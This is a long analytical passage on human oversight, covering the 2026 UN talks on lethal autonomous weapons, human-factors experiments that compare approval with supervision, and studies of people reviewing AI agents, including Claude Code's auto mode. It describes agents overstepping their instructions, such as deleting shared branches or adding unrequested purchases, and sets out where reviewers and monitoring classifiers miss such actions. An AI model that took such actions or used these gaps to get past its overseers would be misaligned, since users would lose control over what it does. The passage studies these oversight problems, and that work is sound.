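Israel went further than Singapore or Finland and objected to the chair's wording as well as Ireland's, because readers might think that a human had to make a determination for each specific use. It denied that IHL requires human determination and argued that such a requirement would contradict indirect control. Israel wanted the paragraph to require only that the use of LAWS comply with IHL, without prescribing how.

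Israel's wording would be suitable if IHL were meant only to produce lawful outcomes, but it leaves out the duty to deliberate that Asaro finds in IHL. It would also be hard to apply before an attack, because whoever decides to use the weapon must first predict whether it will comply.

The United States shared Israel's wish to avoid new rules, but it considered three measures always necessary under the existing law on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. How much assessment people can do depends on the time they have, but they cannot skip it. The United States did not consider it always necessary to be able to deactivate the weapon or intervene in its operation, because these are sometimes not feasible.

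To address Ireland's concern that a long time might pass between a human judgment and the weapon's effects, they suggested that, where feasible, people should be able to call off, pause or redirect an attack, or to watch the weapon and step in. Under this wording, Singapore's air-defence operators would have a much stronger excuse for not intervening than a commander whose drone had a working radio link. The proposal might have bridged much of the gap, but a government could still buy a weapon that nobody can recall and then argue that recalling it was not feasible. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, a weapon's speed does not excuse a failure to take precautions, which closes part of this loophole.

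### Care, capacity and control over effects

Pakistan identified the remaining disagreement most precisely. The United States had suggested that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this but asked what "giving effect" required. If it required only that personnel act with care and diligence, a diligent commander would have done her duty whatever the weapon could do. Pakistan's delegate said that "care is a standard of conduct", whereas capacity is an ability to act.

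A commander could study the map, consult her lawyers and set a sensible time limit, then release a drone that ignores the limit because of a software fault. Despite the care she took, she would be unable to stop the drone.

Pakistan's distinction is sound, but it does not show that someone must be able to intervene during every operation. A limit that reliably keeps the drone within 12 square kilometres implements the commander's judgment even if she cannot contact the drone. Pakistan itself counted limits on area and duration as human control. Its argument is strongest against a weapon whose limits are loose or unreliable but whose users sincerely expect it to comply with the law.

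The ICRC offered a standard that fits this better. It told delegates that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, though IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. In the ICRC's view, existing law already requires anyone using a weapon to control its effects in this way. The ICRC attributed similar views to Switzerland, Ireland and France, and Bulgaria also expressed one.

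A commander can control a weapon's effects through advance limits alone if the limits are tight enough and the surroundings stable enough. If conditions may change in ways that matter, she also needs some way to respond, such as a recall button. However, control over effects is harder to verify than the presence of an operator or a radio link.

### A baseline or a menu

Delegates disagreed just as sharply over whether states had to adopt the measures on the list. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It thought the list was already a minimum, since the list set no fixed limit on the area a weapon could cover or how long it could operate. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Israel wanted the text to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. Canada did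 not regard the listed measures as cumulative obligations, and Australia said it could not support wording that required them in all circumstances.

The chair's opening line for the list made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Norway called this "quite clever". Pakistan's delegate was willing to leave the line unchanged, saying that if the group could not make the measures mandatory, it should not make them optional either.

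In the same debate, the ICRC and the United States disagreed about the word "can". The ICRC noted that two of the measures were modest because they required only that people *can* limit the weapon's effects and deactivate it. The United States thought "can" was too weak for the first of these, because commanders must limit an attack's effects as far as the law requires, and being able to do so is not enough to comply. So even the United States, which wanted to leave more of the means of control to each state, did not always accept an unused capacity as sufficient.

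States came closest to discussing per-decision judgment when they debated the number of engagements. The chair had cut this item from the list because he considered it part of the "scale" of an operation. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway explained, without proposing a number, that a weapon could carry out a certain number of engagements and then need some kind of reauthorisation. A limit of one would require approval of every strike, while a limit of five would be closer to the permission the commander gave her drone.

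Nobody in that afternoon's debate proposed wording that would require a human to approve each strike. Sri Lanka took the strictest position. It wanted active supervision in real time and opposed the words "directly or indirectly", which it called a legal loophole. Even this would require only that a supervisor be ready to intervene, and Sri Lanka said it understood the practical difficulties and would welcome a compromise. The main division was between governments that wanted people to remain able to intervene and those content to rely on measures taken before use.

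### What did the campaigners ask for?

In 2016, Human Rights Watch asked for human control over individual attacks. On 1 September 2026, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the July draft or something stronger. She asked them to keep human oversight through a responsible chain of command, operational limits, the rule that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Her list did not include approval of each strike. She also asked states to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

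Human Rights Watch had not necessarily given up its earlier demand. Docherty was trying to protect a draft that some governments wanted to weaken, and she said that further changes, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, could wait for treaty negotiations.

Banning autonomous weapons that target people would restore much of what supporters of per-decision judgment want, because someone would have to choose the target in every attack aimed at a person. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that covers weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL, including by attacking soldiers who were wounded or trying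 to surrender. It also feared that police would start using these weapons and that armed groups would acquire them.

Even this proposed ban would allow the commander's drone, because the drone targets rocket launchers rather than their crews. The ban would satisfy someone who objects to machines selecting people as targets, but not someone who wants a human to consider each person at risk.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, used broader language when it asked states to reject automated killing and to make sure that people keep meaningful control whenever force is used (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that meaningful responsibility is possible only with such control, and that chains of command must always be human. These principles rule out a text that leaves everything to the machine, but they do not settle whether a human must approve each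 strike or whether effective limits and supervision could be enough.

### The report of 4 September

On Thursday morning the chair circulated a revised draft and told delegates that they had a day and a half left. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring lethal autonomous weapons systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Some governments rejected "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward, and Norway described the draft that afternoon as a "razor-thin landing zone".

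On Friday evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting keep its official date after midnight. He therefore dates the report's adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch dates it to the early hours of 5 September. The United Nations' disarmament office lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

The chair summarised the agreement's contents a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also a machine transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes what governments had removed from the drafts.

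| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December); "human judgement and control" (July) | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that the weapon's use must comply with | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
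| Understanding the weapon | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July) | People can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. It describes the adopted report as limited to international humanitarian law, but that description may be too pessimistic. Australia thought that "international law applicable in armed conflict" would include the law of state responsibility, and Norway expected similar American wording to cover human rights law where it applies in war. But the phrase does not clearly cover police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime, which was one of the ICRC's concerns.

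The removal of references to design and development is surprising, because the governments that resisted a retained capacity to intervene had often argued that people exercise control through design. A commander who relies on limits that engineers built into a weapon needs good reason to believe they work. The adopted report partly addresses this need by retaining measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. But losing the explicit requirements of predictability and reliability weakens the case for control through design more than the case for keeping someone ready to intervene.

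The report also describes LAWS in a way that bears on what counts as a human decision. Just before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood the description. According to the United Nations transcript, a system is not a LAWS if the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, it is still a LAWS. The commander's drone therefore fits the description, because she chose only a type of launcher. If she had sent it against a particular column of launchers on a road, it might not have fit.

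According to another United Nations transcript, Norway had explained the distinction on Tuesday with the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road. Norway said the tanks are a single group because they are together in space and time, even if nobody has picked out each one, while three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not. Israel argued that people have already made the critical judgment once they determine the specific targets. So although the group never agreed on how many judgments an attack needs, it accepted that one human choice can cover several targets if they form a specific group.

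Before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated its understanding that the references to control and human judgment created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood that a weapon could perform autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised earlier. Norway, Ireland and Pakistan had already accepted that constant direct control was not required, so that point was hardly controversial. Türkiye's statement did not address the harder question of whether people must be able to act on a new judgment when circumstances change.

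Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a duty to retain that capacity. The chair described a requirement of control and human judgment, an explanation of how people exercise them, and a set of relevant measures. He also acknowledged that differences between governments remained. The following week, Russia called human control an important element but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Agreement on "control and human judgment" is therefore good evidence that governments reject weapons with no human control at all, but it does little to show that they agree on what control requires.

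### The Review Conference

The experts recommended that the Convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse their text and decide what the group should do next. The conference met in Geneva in the week of 16 November.

Support for treaty negotiations had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the Convention. By early September, Human Rights Watch reported 76 states, including 70 parties, a majority of the Convention's membership. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the ICRC warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But the conference works by consensus, so a majority could not impose a decision.

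Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the conference decided on 20 November that the experts would continue drafting rules until 2028, and left them to recommend whether those rules should be legally binding.

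This gives the group two more years to develop an instrument, but not the negotiating mandate that Austria had asked for. In September, Austria had warned that another round of deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions, and Türkiye said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. If the group keeps deciding by consensus, either country can block it from recommending a treaty.

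## Do people catch more errors by approving each action or by supervising?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments comparing approval with veto. They call requiring a person's approval *management by consent* (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) and giving the person only a veto *management by exception* (level 6).

Neither arrangement has clearly led people to catch more errors. Few experiments compare the two directly, and most of those have been small. How much time people have and what they can see seem to matter at least as much as whether they approve each action or can veto it.

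### Experiments with drones

In an early comparison, published by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper in 2002, one operator supervised up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, operators who approved each action before the automation carried it out did significantly better than those who controlled the drones by hand, and had the best awareness of the situation. But this advantage disappeared in a second study that Ruff ran with other colleagues two years later.

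Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment with 12 people, a mixture of students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. Each of them supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences, in one half-hour session with seven unexpected events and another with 13. The researchers divided them into four groups of three:

- One group saw the schedule of attacks as a table of text.
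- Another saw the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- A third had the timeline, warnings of busy periods ahead, and suggestions for moving an attack to a less busy time.
- In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each step.

The groups performed about equally well in the quieter session, but in the busier one the group that received suggestions did significantly worse than the others. Cummings and Mitchell regard this group as the closest to management by consent, so their result is the opposite of Ruff's. The operators kept asking headquarters to postpone attacks to smooth out a schedule many minutes ahead, and neglected what the drones were doing at the time. This looks more like a fault in the design of the suggestions than a weakness of consent in general.

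The experiment also recorded how often operators destroyed a target after headquarters had cancelled it through a chat message with an audible alert. This happened once in the quieter sessions and seven times in the busier ones. The group with the veto made more of these mistakes than either group with a timeline and manual firing, even though its members had the best grasp of the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell suspect complacency, because these operators let the computer fire without checking its choices against the updated orders. They conclude that, despite its good overall scores, management by exception may be unsuitable for firing weapons but acceptable for reconnaissance.

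The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The four groups of three people made only eight mistakes in total, and the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The group with the table of text fired every weapon by hand and still made more mistakes than the timeline groups, so having to act did not prevent mistakes when the display was poor. No one in the experiment approved a shot that the computer had proposed, because the computer's suggestions concerned only the timetable. For the shots themselves, the experiment compared a veto with manual firing.

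The busier session did produce significantly more wrong targets, whatever the arrangement. The full report on the experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan's *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), helps explain why. They measured how long drones waited for an operator's attention. For 63% of this time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, the operator had not noticed that the drone needed anything. More automation shortened the time operators spent giving commands, but did not reliably help them notice problems. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* similarly reports that, even under management by exception, lapses of awareness reduced the number of drones one person could handle by 36%, compared with a model that left out such delays.

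Automation can also give a supervisor more to check. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, review later experiments for the US Air Force. In one, participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high because they checked the suggestions of an aid they knew was imperfect. In another, participants assigned tasks to drones and then planned the routes. They were faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. Ruff and Calhoun think people lose track of which level of automation is in force. Requiring approval for some actions and offering only a veto on others could cause the same confusion, although that division may be sensible in other respects.

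### What goes wrong under approval

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the cockpit automation misapplied a sound instruction. The pilots could refuse the proposed action but often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation had misapplied the instruction, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

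*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) attributes this to how pilots monitor a highly automated cockpit. They check the instruments that should confirm what they expect instead of scanning all of them. On some aircraft, when a pilot enters a different runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. A pilot who checks only that the runway has changed may carry on without noticing that the limits are gone. Likewise, an approver who asks only whether an action does what they wanted can answer correctly and still let an error through.

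Showing people the relevant information is not always enough. In one simulator study that Olson reviews, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to find an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Time pressure makes this worse because people use less information, give more weight to whatever they consider most important, and tend to stick to one strategy.

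Telling approvers to be suspicious of the machine may not help them catch more errors. Olson's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts if they trusted air traffic control highly or if they had little trust in the automation. Suspicion helps only if someone knows what to look for, and the pilots had trouble predicting what the automation would do.

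Olson and Sarter's experiment is good evidence that consent can fail among trained professionals. But they tested no group that had only a veto, so the experiment does not show that the same pilots would have done better by supervising. Repeated requests for approval also wear people down. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

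### What goes wrong under supervision

As automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots less often did the wrong thing and more often failed to act. Olson attributes many of these failures to the uneven demands of the job. People perform best at moderate workloads. With too little to do, they get bored and monitor poorly, and with too much, they fixate on a few prominent signals. Cockpit automation tends to reduce work when there is already little, as in cruising flight, and add to it during departure and arrival, so a supervisor may be bored for hours and then overwhelmed within minutes.

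Supervisors who do notice a problem may not understand it. Olson describes a simulator study of a system that automatically loaded air traffic control instructions into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft. When an instruction was to "descend" to an altitude above them, they were less likely to notice the contradiction, and the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb. Some then lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was working normally. Drivers who must take over from a self-driving car after a long automated stretch have a similar difficulty.

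Such a supervisor fails the timing condition for readiness because they take too long to understand the situation, even if the alarm was immediate and the controls work. Such mistakes can be serious with weapons like the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that armies often run in a mode close to management by exception. Mitchell and colleagues recall that a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the war with Iraq, killing three people.

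A supervisor also has to decide when a problem justifies intervening, whereas an approver doesn't, because each action waits for an answer. If an air traffic controller steps in early, the aircraft might not have needed help, and the controller loses some of the benefit of letting pilots choose their own routes. If the controller waits until the danger is obvious, too little time may be left. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the dilemma of management by exception. They explored it with working controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers, whom they taught the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would have more freedom and controllers would deal with exceptions.

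Someone who supervises several machines also has to choose which to neglect. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one overloaded operator concentrated on two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes without realising that it had stopped carrying out its mission, and missed six targets. Neglecting half the drones for a while worked better for destroying targets, but it would be a poor way to guard against unlawful strikes, since nobody is watching the neglected drones.

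### People reviewing AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have run controlled studies of the newer task of checking the work of AI agents that write code, use websites or manage email. These studies have more participants than the drone experiments, and researchers can count errors more precisely.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a "silent" defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants acted as approvers, since they had to get a passing result and be satisfied with the code before handing it over. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

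Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Confidence was a poor guide to success, because participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect after finding it, so the difference does not prove that slower review catches more. But successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time without typing, which fits the idea that they were reading and thinking.

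A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible defect, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and only six people contributed to the second figure. If the effect is real, an occasional drill is unlikely to keep an organisation's reviewers alert until the next actual fault.

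Better displays can speed people up without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The last tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

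*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that because output review is weak, people need to supervise agents while they are running. Output review is weak, but that alone does not show that supervision works better. No participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to watch for trouble and stop the agent in time, and the drone and cockpit studies give little reason to expect that they would have done so reliably.

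The study closest to a direct comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry oversaw an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went beyond it, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

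One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| | Approve every action | Approve what the AI model refers | Write standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
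| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The second group's filter referred every overstepping action to a person and left more time for each request, about 12 seconds instead of 8. Yet people in this group approved 46% of the overstepping actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people judged better when they had fewer cases.

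Standing rules, a form of design-level control, did worse than either alternative, mostly because people approved overstepping actions when asked, not because they wrote careless rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on each action those rules covered, and they approved two-thirds of the overstepping ones. The few "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overstepping actions, while the "allow" rules let 15 through.

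Yan's participants may not have regarded all these actions as errors. Someone who approves a $25 lounge pass may simply want it, even though nobody asked the assistant to buy one. The simulation involved no real money or messages, so participants had little reason to be careful. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short to produce the fatigue of a working day. The experiment compared approving every action with approving only those the model referred to the user. It did not test a veto with a time limit, because every referred action had to wait for the user.

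### A worked example

An invented case shows how these findings combine. An organisation runs software agents that take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and one person has five hours a day to oversee them.

A person who must approve each of the 1,000 actions in five hours has 18 seconds for each. If they recognise 40% of harmful actions at this speed, about the rate at which programmers resolved silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, they stop 4 of the 10.

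Now suppose that the agents act by themselves and a filter alerts the person to suspicious actions. It flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions (80%) and about 20 of the 990 harmless ones (2%). The person has 28 cases to review and more than ten minutes for each. If they recognise 90% of the flagged harmful actions, they identify 7.2 on average. But some of these will have done their damage before the person reaches a decision. If the person can stop only half of them in time, they prevent 3.6, fewer than if they had reviewed each action before approving it.

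With 10 harmful actions a day, the two results are

**stopped by approval = 10 × *a***

**stopped by supervision = 10 × *f* × *d* × *s***

where *a* is the share of harmful actions the approver recognises, *f* is the share the filter flags, *d* is the share of flagged harmful actions that the supervisor recognises, and *s* is the share of those that they can still stop. With the other figures unchanged, supervision is better as long as *s* is above 0.4 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9), or about 56%.

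| Assumption | Stopped by approval | Stopped by supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures, every recognised action stoppable | 4 | 7.2 |
| Only half stoppable in time | 4 | 3.6 |
| The filter flags 40% of harmful actions instead of 80% | 4 | 3.6 |
| The supervisor recognises 54% of flagged harmful actions instead of 90% | 4 | 4.3 |
| The approver recognises 60% of harmful actions instead of 40% | 6 | 7.2 |

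In the last three rows, every action recognised as harmful can still be stopped. The most doubtful assumption is that people will recognise 90% of harmful actions if they have ten minutes for each. The table's 54% figure comes from Yan's participants, who blocked that share of overstepping actions when a model selected the cases for them. Ten minutes is far longer than the 12 seconds they took, but a reviewer may not use all of it. At 54%, the advantage of supervision almost disappears, and if it is also true that only half of the recognised actions can be stopped, the person stops about 2 harmful actions.

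The formula doesn't include the filter's false alarms, but they reduce the time the supervisor has for each case. If the filter flagged 20% of harmless actions instead of 2%, the person would have 206 cases to review and less than 90 seconds for each. Recognition would probably fall, but only testing could show by how much.

False alarms also affect what the reviewer expects. Someone who approves every action sees one harmful action in every 100, while more than a quarter of the actions are harmful for someone who sees only flagged ones. The higher rate should help the second reviewer stay alert. But if only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the filter would still flag about 20 harmless ones a day, and more than 95% of the alerts would be false.

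The number of harmful actions doesn't affect which arrangement stops a larger share, as long as people's rate of recognizing them doesn't change. Which harmful actions get through also matters, because a filter may miss the strangest ones, which an approver would at least see. If one of the two actions the filter misses would wipe the company's records, stopping 7 small harms instead of 4 doesn't make up for that.

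The organisation could avoid the timing problem by holding each flagged action until the person has reviewed it. Then *s* is 1, and the person stops about 7 harmful actions while the other 972 actions go ahead without delay. This is management by consent for 28 actions and no human review for the rest. It delays about 20 harmless actions a day, which matters little for a system that sends invoices but is unworkable for a gun that has seconds to stop a rocket.

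### How much does the person contribute?

Counting errors requires knowing which actions were errors, and this may be unclear for months or forever. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure that does not need this information. It estimates how much of the final outcome comes from the person and how much from the machine.

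The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how uncertain something is. An event that is equally likely to happen or not has an entropy of 1 bit, and one whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. In Douer and Meyer's example, a weapon classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator makes the final decision. The operator's share is

**human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)**

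where *Z* is the final decision, *Y* is the machine's classification, *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the decision, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the classification. If knowing what the machine recommended is enough to predict what will happen, the person contributes nothing.

Suppose that the machine recommends attacking 50 objects out of 100 and leaving the other 50 alone. The operator overrules five recommendations of each kind. The final result is still 50 attacks, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision correctly 90% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

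−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The operator's share is therefore 47%. An operator who overruled 1% of each kind of recommendation would have a share of about 8%, and one who always agreed would have a share of zero. However, an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, because the share measures how much the operator influences decisions, not how good those decisions are.

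Douer and Meyer also calculate what an ideal operator would do if they knew exactly how accurate the machine was and combined its advice optimally with their own observations. The result depends mainly on the sensitivity of each, meaning how well they can tell targets from other objects. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share falls below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. When both are equally good, the share is about 40% to 60%. When both are equally poor, it rises to between 60% and 80%, because the machine's advice is of little use.

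An operator who agrees with a much better machine is therefore acting rationally rather than lazily, and forcing them to disagree more often would produce more mistakes. Douer and Meyer conclude that merely keeping a human in the loop can be futile and, like Crootof, warn that the operator may unfairly take the blame. People contribute substantially if they have information that the machine lacks, or if they weigh the consequences of mistakes very differently from the machine's designers.

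In this model, approval and veto can give the same result. The operator makes the final decision in both cases, but must act to allow the attack under approval and to stop it under veto. The model assumes, however, that the operator always decides before the weapon fires and never gets tired, hurried or bored, which are the conditions that caused problems in the experiments. It also assumes that the person and the machine observe unrelated features of the object, such as its appearance and its radar signature. An operator who sees only what the machine displays can add less than the model predicts.

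A laboratory test in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) supports the model's main prediction. People's measured contribution was smaller when the system was better at telling the two kinds of case apart, and larger when they were better at it themselves. Participants also judged their contribution fairly accurately. This doesn't contradict the misplaced confidence reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, because someone may know how heavily they rely on a machine without knowing whether it is right.

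The measure has a serious gap when applied to supervisory readiness. If a machine makes no mistakes for a month, a supervisor who examines every recommendation and correctly accepts it has a share of zero, and so does one who is asleep, because the machine's recommendation fully predicts the outcome in both cases. Only drills with deliberate faults would distinguish the two supervisors.

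## How is oversight of AI agents divided between approval and supervision?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. The user gives an instruction and the model chooses an action. Software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next one. This continues until the model finishes the task or asks a question, or until the user stops it. A single sentence from the user can therefore set off hundreds of actions that the user never specified.

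Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and programmers often keep copies of their branches on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone approving each step would have had no reason to object to listing the branches. The deletion was the step that mattered, but the command would have looked much like the user's request.

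### Prompts, automatic approval, interruption and rollback

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. A permission prompt shows the proposed action and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Users who tire of the prompts can write rules that allow certain commands, click "don't ask again", or switch to a mode that bypasses all prompts.

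Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans on 14 August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. A second AI model reviews most other actions and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user authorised. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

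Automatic mode is mainly design-level control. The company and the user decide in advance what the second model should block, and the user judges an action only when the agent asks or gets stuck. If the second model wrongly allows an action, the user sees no prompt. The user is ready to intervene only if they happen to be watching.

A user watching the agent can interrupt and redirect it at any moment. An interruption works like a veto, except that the agent doesn't announce each action and wait a few seconds for an objection.

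Rollback restores an earlier state after the action. Programmers use version control software, which keeps old versions of their files, so they can usually undo a bad edit days later. Rollback therefore lengthens the time to harm, sometimes enough for a supervisor who was away from the screen to put things right. But rollback can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again, and a command that discards unsaved work leaves nothing to restore.

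In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent would take an average of four irreversible actions in every 500.

### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled agent use from late 2025 and early 2026. It examined single actions by agents that thousands of customers had built, and whole sessions of Claude Code, which then still asked for approval by default. To protect privacy, the researchers had a Claude model classify the sessions rather than reading them themselves.

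New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic concludes from extensive data on actual use that users oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

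The same study found that people had some part in 87% of the actions customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifying model sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may stop doing it on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

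The agent itself provides some oversight by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. These stops help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, which it apparently did not do in the case of the branches.

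### Better supervisors, or people who have stopped checking?

The increase in interruptions is the best evidence that experienced users are still paying attention. If they had stopped watching, interruptions should have fallen as automatic approval rose. Many of them have probably also learned which tasks the agent handles badly and can save their attention for those.

But users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes, and most of the interruptions in the study seem to be about getting the work done. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In other cases users had got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study's list of common reasons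 has no separate category for dangerous actions.

The interruption rate could also rise without anyone becoming more attentive. Users who see an approval prompt can object by refusing it, but users without prompts have to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 3% of turns with prompts and 13% of turns without them, however experienced they are. Increasing the share of turns without prompts from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 7%. In this invented example, the switch away from prompts alone would account for half of the increase Anthropic observed.

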